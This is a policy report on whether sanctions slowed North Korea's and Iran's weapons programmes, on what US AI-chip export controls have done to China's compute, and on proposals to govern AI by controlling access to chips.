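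North Korea built its missile programme on foreign technology. It acquired Soviet Scud missiles through Egypt in 1976, copied them, and began testing its own versions in 1984. By 2012 it could build most of a large rocket's first stage. Procurement denial becomes less effective each time a country learns to make another part at home, and this loss is close to permanent because the country's engineers retain the knowledge.

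Analysts cited by Wu say the frequent launches of 2026 may mean that North Korea is close to mass-producing some short-range weapons, possibly for export to Russia. A laboratory can build one prototype from a handful of smuggled components, but a factory needs a steady supply, which gives customs officers more chances to intercept shipments. If North Korea still imports everyday electronics on the scale that the 2012 debris suggests, its production could be easier to disrupt than its research. Nobody outside the country knows how many of those parts it now makes itself.

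Much less is known about Russia's technical help than about its purchases of shells and missiles. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) describes cooperation between the two countries as growing, but that could mean troops and ammunition as easily as missile designs. In 2025, the MSMT said that Russia had passed back data on how North Korean ballistic missiles performed in the war, and that this had improved their guidance. Such data would be valuable and hard to get any other way, because a test into the sea can't show how a missile performs against modern air defences. There is even less evidence of Russian help with enrichment. Euronews described the Russian connection as unclear after Grossi's visit to Seoul in April 2026.

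Russia's wartime help cannot explain the main milestones, because they came before it. North Korea had completed all six nuclear tests and flown intercontinental missiles by 2017. Its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile flew in April 2023, four months before its first known arms shipments to Russia. Russia is more likely to have helped with the spy satellite that North Korea put into orbit that November. Two attempts had failed earlier in the year, and Kim had met President Putin at a Russian space centre in September. But North Korea had launched a satellite without such help in 2012, and engineers often succeed on a third attempt after two failures.

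Russia may have contributed more by weakening the sanctions, since it bought banned weapons and ended the UN panel. The expansion since 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what well-enforced sanctions could achieve. The years from 2018 to 2022 are a fairer test, since the export bans were in force and Russia was not yet a major arms customer. North Korea paused its long-range launches for the first four of those years, but spent part of the time developing the solid-fuel missile that flew in 2023.

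## Do Iran and North Korea make sanctions look weaker than they are?

Iran and North Korea both advanced their nuclear programmes under some of the heaviest sanctions any country has faced, but judging sanctions by these two cases may understate how well they work against nuclear weapons. A government that fears sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so other countries have no reason to sanction it and it never appears in a list of sanctions cases. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the list leaves out the countries where the threat worked.

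### How a threat can succeed unseen

Suppose leaders start a weapons programme when

$$B > p \times S$$

where $B$ is what the bomb is worth to them, $S$ is the loss that sanctions would cause, and $p$ is the probability they give to sanctions following. Take 20 invented governments that all value a bomb at 10. Twelve depend heavily on the United States and would lose 30 under sanctions. The other eight have few ties to it and would lose 4.

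| | Expected loss if the threat looks empty ($p$ = 0.1) | Expected loss if the threat is credible ($p$ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 dependent governments | 3, so all start | 24, so none starts |
| 8 insulated governments | 0.4, so all start | 3.2, so all start |

With a credible threat, only the eight insulated governments start programmes. The United States sanctions them, but none stops, because each would rather lose 4 than give up a programme worth 10. A researcher who studies only cases where sanctions were imposed counts eight failures out of eight and misses the 12 programmes the threat prevented.

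Imposed sanctions can still succeed when a government has misjudged the threat. If two of the 12 dependent governments had started weapons work because they thought the threat was empty, they would stop once they took it seriously, and imposed sanctions would then have succeeded in two cases out of ten.

The success rate of imposed sanctions would be just as low if the 12 had never wanted a bomb, so the low rate is compatible with successful deterrence but isn't evidence of it.

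### Miller's test

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for that evidence in the timing. He argued that the American threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties for nuclear proliferation into law and Washington began imposing them regularly. If the threat deterred anyone, dependence on the United States should have reduced the chance of seeking nuclear weapons much more after that change than before it. In simplified form, his test estimates

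$$\text{chance of a programme} = f(\beta_1 D + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 D P + \text{controls})$$

where $D$ is a country's dependence on the United States and $P$ is 1 for the years after the change and 0 before. The argument predicts that $\beta_3$ is negative.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University found the predicted pattern in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that only insulated, inward-looking regimes had pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. He notes that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple afterwards. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), attributes most of the decline in interest in nuclear weapons to American policy.

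Miller counts deterrence as a success when a state never starts a programme. He judges imposed sanctions by whether a state gave up a programme it already had. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, imposed sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases, according to a discussion of the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XI-9*. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

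South Korea and Taiwan are his main examples of governments that misjudged the threat. Both started programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws, and both relied on the United States for trade and military support. Under American pressure, South Korea dropped its planned purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976. This was some months before the first of the new laws, so it is better evidence that private American pressure worked than that the legislation did. Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop similar work, but later resumed some of it in secret, and the United States had to intervene again in 1988.

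Miller also allows for sanctions that do more harm than the target government expected. He argues that Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down because they had prepared for American sanctions and then faced much broader international ones.

### Cross-country studies that point elsewhere

Bryan Early (2012) separated the demand for nuclear weapons from the supply of what a country needs to build them. On the demand side, he found that sanctions tended to increase a country's nuclear development, which he attributed to its greater sense of insecurity. On the supply side, he found no evidence that sanctions kept countries from critical materials, technology or finance. Early's measures of success, less nuclear development or less access to those inputs, are closer to this report's question about pace than Miller's measure is.

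But Early's demand result may reflect reverse causation, since governments often impose sanctions in response to nuclear progress. The supply result is harder to dismiss, though sanctions could have delayed particular purchases without the effect showing up in broad national data.

Etel Solingen (2012) judged success by whether a government changed its nuclear policy, and looked for the reasons in domestic politics. In her account, leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment for growth need good standing abroad, so they are more likely to give way. Leaders supported by protected industries and state bureaucracies lose less from isolation, and sanctions can even strengthen those supporters by shutting out foreign competition.

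Solingen and Miller would therefore expect much the same countries to seek the bomb, but they disagree about why the others hold back. In Solingen's account, trade-dependent leaders would have avoided nuclear weapons even if Congress had never threatened sanctions. South Korea fits this account poorly, because it was already growing quickly through exports when it started its programme. Iran fits better, since Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 by promising sanctions relief. North Korea's leaders face no election in which sanctions could help a rival.

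The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 40 scholars and officials, separately rated how well UN sanctions coerced a target to change its behaviour, constrained what it could do, and signalled that it had broken a norm. The consortium's preliminary findings, in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), cover 56 episodes, including Iran and North Korea but also civil wars and terrorist groups. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report lower success rates from the consortium's later work.

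| Aim | Weakest outcome that counts as effective | Rate in 2012 | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | The target meets most of the Security Council's objectives | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | The target's costs rise, and it makes minor changes of strategy or has difficulty continuing | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | The Council states a norm and strongly stigmatises the target | 43% | 27% |

Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's database codebook (2019), any of these counts only if UN sanctions also at least reinforced the other measures in use. The thresholds are the same in both documents, so the consortium must have changed some ratings or added episodes. New episodes alone would explain the fall for constraining only if there were at least 25 and none met the threshold, so changed ratings probably account for much of it.

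The rates for constraining do not show how often sanctions slowed weapons programmes, because the definition does not require a delay. A government that pays more and changes suppliers can count as effectively constrained even if it finishes on schedule. The codebook lists a delay in the forbidden activity as a sign of only slight extra cost, which scores 3 out of 5 and counts as a mixed result.

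Success at signalling doesn't show that sanctions deterred other states either. The consortium rated how clearly the Council stated the norm and how isolated the target became, but a third country's decision not to build a bomb would not affect the score. Its database starts with sanctions that the UN imposed, so it has the same selection problem as other lists of sanctions cases.

### How strong is the case for deterrence?

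Miller's test depends on very few new programmes. Suppose 40 per cent of the world's states depend heavily on the United States, and two states start programmes for reasons unrelated to it. The chance that neither is dependent is

$$0.6^2 = 36\%$$

That would happen by chance too often to prove much. Miller's comparison with earlier decades provides more evidence, since dependent states did start programmes then, but one or two disputed cases could still matter a good deal.

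Threats are also hard to observe, because a diplomat can deliver one privately and a government that drops an idea after hearing it has good reason to keep quiet. In the discussion of Miller's book, Julia Macdonald pointed out that his evidence comes mainly from American records and from what the threatened governments did, and that he has less evidence of how they reasoned. Taiwan, for example, might have believed the threat and continued because it thought it could hide the work. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside these governments would have improved the book.

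American protection is probably the most serious rival explanation. Miller measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the number of American troops in a country. Troops give a government something to lose, but they also protect it, so it has less need for a bomb. Protection alone can't explain the change in the late 1970s, because South Korea started its programme with American troops already stationed there. But the United States had withdrawn a division in 1971, which gave South Korea's leaders reason to doubt the protection would last. Comparing countries that traded heavily with the United States but had no American protection would help separate the two explanations.

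Other rules changed in the same decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls a few years later. Miller found that both treaty membership and dependence on the United States reduced the chance of a programme. He noted that the treaty was not enough by itself, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also doubted that export controls could explain the pattern, because they applied to everyone, while new programmes stopped altogether only among countries firmly aligned with the United States. This is a good argument, although export controls may still have slowed countries that did start programmes.

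The United States did not apply its policy consistently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and gave it military aid despite its nuclear programme. Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to the discussion, saw such exceptions as a reason to doubt that the policy was effective. They do weaken the claim that the threat was always credible, but other governments couldn't count on a war in a neighbouring country to get them the same treatment.

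American pressure probably discouraged some allies from building nuclear weapons. It is much less certain how many it discouraged, and how much of the pressure came from economic threats rather than the possible loss of military protection.

### Do financial measures deter too?

Miller's sample ends in 2000, before the action against Banco Delta Asia and the secondary sanctions on Iran. The threats he studied mostly concerned trade, aid and military support. No study seems to have tested whether threats to a country's banking links deter in the same way.

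Financial measures could plausibly reach more countries. A government may trade little with the United States and receive no American aid, but still need banks that depend on dollars. In the earlier example, if exclusion from banking raised the insulated governments' losses from 4 to 20, their expected loss under a credible threat would be 16. That is more than the bomb is worth to them, so they would no longer start a weapons programme.

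Governments can also prepare for financial measures once they have seen them used. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that a history of strong sanctions makes future threats more credible, but also gives likely targets a reason to avoid trading closely with the country that might sanction them. They also argue that sanctions do most damage when the target doesn't expect them. Deterrence, however, works only if governments do expect them. The measures that hurt Iran most in 2012 may have influenced its leaders partly because they were new, and the next government to consider a bomb will have had years to study them.

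There may never be good evidence on whether financial measures deter other countries from starting weapons programmes. So few countries were starting them by 2000 that a further fall would be hard to detect, let alone attribute to those measures.

### If Miller is right about deterrence

Miller's argument implies that sanctions will usually fail against governments like those of Iran and North Korea, which had little to lose from American penalties and went ahead with their weapons programmes anyway. It therefore does not support the claim that sanctions slowed either programme. The poor results in these two countries are weak evidence about threats of sanctions against South Korea or Taiwan, but they are still the right evidence about Iran and North Korea. A government determined enough to accept sanctions is also likely to protect its weapons budget when income falls. The same sanctions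 might well slow a less committed government more.

Dependence on other countries also matters. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions succeeded in almost half of cases where trade between the sanctioning country and the target had exceeded 10 per cent of the target's GDP, compared with a third overall. North Korea trades overwhelmingly with China, so by this reasoning a Chinese threat would have had the best chance of deterring it. In a later article, Miller argued that a civilian nuclear energy programme makes sanctions more damaging to a would-be weapons state, but Iran's only nuclear power station similarly depends on Russian fuel.

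Keeping sanctions on these two countries might still discourage others. Kaplow (2014) found strong support for the idea that states' compliance with the international system against nuclear proliferation depends on that system's track record. Lifting North Korea's sanctions without concessions could therefore make the next threat of sanctions less believable, even if the current ones no longer have much effect on its programme. Nobody has measured this benefit, and supporters could use it to justify almost any sanctions indefinitely.

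Deterrence also requires that a government can avoid punishment by holding back. Miller made this point in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If $q$ is the probability that sanctions come even without a weapons programme, leaders start one when

$$B > (p - q) \times S$$

For a dependent government in the example, $p$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 30. If $q$ is 0.1, starting a programme adds an expected loss of 21, and the government does not start one. If $q$ rises to 0.5, the added loss falls to 9, and the government starts a programme.

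Miller thought the United States had been raising $q$ for decades. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its banned weapons programmes, backed the overthrow of Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his own, and left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. North Korea's plutonium programme stayed frozen for eight years under the Agreed Framework, but Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. (North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme, so the failure was not Washington's alone.)

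This history probably matters far more to Iran than to an ally such as South Korea, which has little reason to expect American sanctions if it stays non-nuclear.

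## What have export controls on AI chips done so far?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Its aim is to keep its lead in AI, not to enforce an agreement, but these controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can restrain AI by withholding compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

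To work, the controls must leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have and delay its AI models. They do not have to lower its national income, because they are a form of procurement denial.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, released the first controls on 7 October 2022. It has revised them several times since, including the rules on chipmaking equipment in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

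The United States still keeps its best chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, from China. For older chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence. Since 15 January 2026 it has decided case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets the limit mainly by "total processing performance":

$$\text{performance} = \text{peak operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bits per number}$$

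An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, under the limit of 21,000. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

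A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of performance to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about as much as 760 H200s:

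$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

This is a low threshold, because leading developers use tens of thousands of chips or more. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between sites. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. According to the rule, these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

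Congress may soon tighten export controls further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving the allied governments 150 days to match the American rules. The third, the Chip Security Act, covers chips after they leave the United States.

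### Tracking chips after a sale

The United States does not yet have a general requirement to track exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to introduce one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, statements by the companies, and "pings".

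With a ping, a computer at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes $t$ milliseconds puts an upper limit on the distance $d$:

$$d \leq \frac{200\,t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 6 milliseconds is at most 600 km away, which rules out China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can also cause it. The method also works only if no other device can answer in the chip's place.

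The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

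The choice of tracking method could matter more than whether tracking is possible. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department rely on "periodic" audits alone. An operator who knows the audit date can bring chips back before the visit.

### Legal sales

Nvidia's licensed sales to China were small in 2026. In July a US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200 chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China had also begun to require import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under those licences in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company reportedly had American permission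 for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia took in from data-centre products worldwide that quarter.

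### How much compute does China have?

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This method is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and software. An H200 counts as one H100, although its larger and faster memory lets it run many models more quickly.

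*Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, still less than an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

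Huawei's main difficulty is making enough chips, and it is short of one component in particular. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use in 2026, and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 it expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

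$$73 \times 3 \approx 220 \quad\text{in 2026} \qquad\qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100 \quad\text{in 2028}$$

On these figures, Huawei makes about 0.5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year, and would make about 1 per cent as much in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

China's share of the world's compute must be larger than its share of production, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, imported under licence, got from smugglers or rented abroad. The share also depends on whether one counts chips by location or by user, as when a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk argued that the US government can't know how China is using compute unless it makes providers identify their customers. Any percentage for China's share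 has a wide margin of error, although Huawei's output makes it very unlikely that China has close to as much compute as the United States.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Huawei makes so few chips that smuggling could matter a lot. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the charges are true, the goods in this one case were worth slightly more than all the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in its best-known quarter of legal trade. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of what Horinger holds.

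Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore company rents compute in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. BIS opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government may therefore have diplomatic reasons not to fully enforce its own export controls.

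Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. At a Senate hearing in December, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Prosecutions show that the trade exists but, as with money laundering, they don't reliably indicate its size.

Chinese companies may also have got American chips abroad without smuggling. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let such companies buy Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. Until November 2026, renting chips was even easier than buying them. Data on exports to China would not include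 any of this compute, even though Chinese developers could train models on it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best publicly available American models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap in what the two countries can build is larger.

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by taking a Chinese model's test score and finding when an American model first reached it. The result depends on the test. A Chinese model may be three months behind at programming and a year behind at some less common task. Developers can also train for the tests that people watch.

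A gap of some months is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Suppose the compute behind the best American models grows fourfold every year, and Chinese developers always have a fourteenth as much, which is roughly how Horinger compares with Colossus 2. If they used it equally well, they would be behind by

$$\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 4} \approx 1.9\ \text{years}$$

or about 23 months. The comparison is rough, because no country trains all its models in its largest data centre. But it suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to make up for part of the shortage, or have more compute than their own country's data centres would indicate. Much of the controls' effect seems to fade between the supply of chips and the quality of the models.

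DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, shows how far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's. The company says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This work is inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model.

Training a model from scratch is harder to move to Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei's processors had played a role in training it, but nobody outside the companies knew how large. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei-led team later said it had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, which refines an existing model, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines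 a bigger claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan is right, China can already train large models without Nvidia, though perhaps at a higher cost.

### Do the controls hold China back or help its chip industry?

The shortage of memory is the best evidence that the controls hold China back. Huawei would presumably make more AI chips if it could get the parts, and American rules restrict both the memory and the machines for making it. DeepSeek's pricing also suggests a chip shortage, because in April the company expected to lower the price of V4-Pro only later in the year, once Huawei made more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Epoch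 AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

Those who think the controls have backfired point to what China has built since the controls began. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* described Chinese chips starting to run popular models and Chinese developers releasing models that need less compute. By August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, by James's account, and China was rationing imports of a chip its companies had once been desperate to buy. Huawei now has customers such as DeepSeek that help it find and fix faults in its software, and it might not have won them if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

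This is good evidence that the controls helped Huawei sell chips, but weaker evidence that they caused China's chip industry to grow. Hugging Face notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the current AI boom. The Chinese government already wanted to replace foreign chips, so some of this growth would have happened without the controls.

Both readings can also be right at different times. In a hypothetical example, China without controls imports 100 units of compute a year and makes 5, with its own output growing by 30 per cent a year. With controls, it imports only 20 units a year, but its own output doubles every year.

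| Year | New compute without controls | New compute with controls | Total without controls | Total with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 25 | 105 | 25 |
| 4 | 111 | 60 | 431 | 155 |
| 6 | 119 | 180 | 664 | 435 |
| 8 | 131 | 660 | 919 | 1,435 |

In this scenario, the controls leave China with less new compute than it would have had without them for five years, and more from the sixth year. If its output grew by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, it would not get more until the ninth year. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive therefore has much more reason to favour the controls than someone who is worried about the 2030s.

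China is probably still in the early years of this table. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued for keeping the controls because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, refusing the chips would deprive China of more computing power until then than it gained from domestic production, even if the controls had caused all of that production. But China was never likely to get three million H200s in 2026. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to about 80,000 chips.

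The controls' effect on Chinese models is less certain than their effect on China's compute, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. American companies spend several times as much on AI as Chinese ones and would have more compute even if Nvidia could sell to everyone, so attributing the whole gap to the controls would exaggerate their effect.

Chinese developers can narrow the gap without extra chips by reading American research and training their models on the answers that American models give. They have also had good ideas of their own. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with only $5.6 million of computing, although that figure excludes the experiments before the final training run. The chip shortage may have pushed DeepSeek to economise, but it had less money than its American rivals and would have had reason to do so anyway.

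China's own import licences have made the comparison even harder. Before 2026, if a Chinese company didn't have enough Nvidia chips, American rules were probably the reason. Now the reason may be that Beijing wants it to buy from Huawei, in which case a gap between Chinese and American models would partly reflect Beijing's choice.

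## Which lessons carry over to enforcement through computing power?

The American chip controls serve one country's policy towards a rival. Several groups of researchers want to use control over compute more widely, to hold governments and companies to agreed rules on AI. Some have borrowed directly from the rules against money laundering.

### What the proposals take from finance

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed something close to a FATF for AI. Its International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each had adopted the agreed safety rules and could enforce them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can already ban a country's airlines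 if the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

When FATF grey-lists a country, much of the punishment comes from banks' caution. Members of the new organisation would instead write the trade bans into their own laws, and in the stricter version they would have to do so to keep their own certificates. Governments usually have to find the will to impose sanctions, but here the bans would apply unless governments acted together to prevent them. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement might unravel if an important market left.

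They expect enforcement to bring national laws up to a common standard. A FATF-like body could realistically do this, since Morse's finding that listing leads states to pass laws has held up much better than her estimate of how much money listed states lose. The import ban looks harder to operate. If it covered everything an uncertified AI system had helped design, it could cover much of world trade, and governments would want exemptions, as they did for North Korean coal in 2016. The plan also leaves out military AI.

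*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies that rent out compute should have to check who their customers are, as banks must. A provider would identify a customer and its real owners before letting it use more than a set amount of compute, and would report high-risk customers to the government. One possible warning sign the paper lists is that the customer comes from a country on FATF's black list. Egan and Heim expect the scheme to help governments see who is training the most powerful models and cut off dangerous customers. A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip.

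Egan and Heim also report that American regulators did not enforce their reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then started splitting large payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could split a training run between several providers in the same way.

Compute should be easier to police in one respect, because providers bill by the chip-hour and so already measure each customer's use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers who own their chips don't need a provider, so rules enforced through providers would miss them. Banking rules, which also work through intermediaries, have this gap to a lesser degree.

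The more recent drafts include ways to stop AI training as well as observe it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would use customer checks, licences and export restrictions to block oversized training runs before they start. The paper compares this to withholding income tax from wages before the employee receives them.

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. In the draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual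 arithmetic steps of a computation, and requires approval for those above 10²². Every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Members refuse chip sales to outsiders by default, and can use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who continues to pursue superintelligence.

Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to hold a licence at the same figure, 10²⁴. Their plan could do some good if most countries improved their laws. But the MIRI draft fails if a single developer anywhere builds superintelligence, so it needs much better enforcement than FATF has ever had.

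### How chips differ from money

A sanctioned government can replace one kind of money with another, or do without it. Iran has settled arms deals without transferring currency, and North Korea replaced much of its lost export income with stolen cryptocurrency. A developer without advanced chips has to make do with slower, rented or smuggled ones, but it can also use better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an innovation that reduces the compute needed for a capability also lets a developer do more with the chips it has. Researchers therefore multiply compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute", so halving the compute a developer needs helps it as much as doubling its chips.

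Chips come from far fewer suppliers than money does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The American banks that process dollar payments are also a bottleneck, but a buyer and seller can avoid them by agreeing to use another currency. Chip buyers have no comparable alternative to TSMC yet, although China is trying to build one.

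Large groups of chips are also easier to detect than suspicious payments. A payment for a weapons part looks much like any other payment, while satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet their draft sets the limit at 16 chips, less than 1/600 of the number that satellites can reliably detect.

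Financial tracking may not help much in finding a cluster as small as 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would hardly stand out in a company's accounts. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, and together the eight focus more on watching known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less compute.

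Companies already own some of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The researchers attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so those 1.12 million would be enough for at least 11 training runs at once. Barnett also warns that a government expecting a ban may stockpile chips, much as one expecting sanctions builds up foreign reserves.

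Unlike reserves, chips lose their usefulness within a few years even if nobody spends them, so controls should tighten with time. Better software can outrun this, though. Suppose a country loses a fifth of its chips every year and can't replace any, while published research cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years its effective compute, relative to the start, is

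$$0.8^3 \times 3^3 \approx 14$$

It has about half its chips left, but they can do 14 times as much. A ban on new chips would not keep a fixed capability out of its reach for long.

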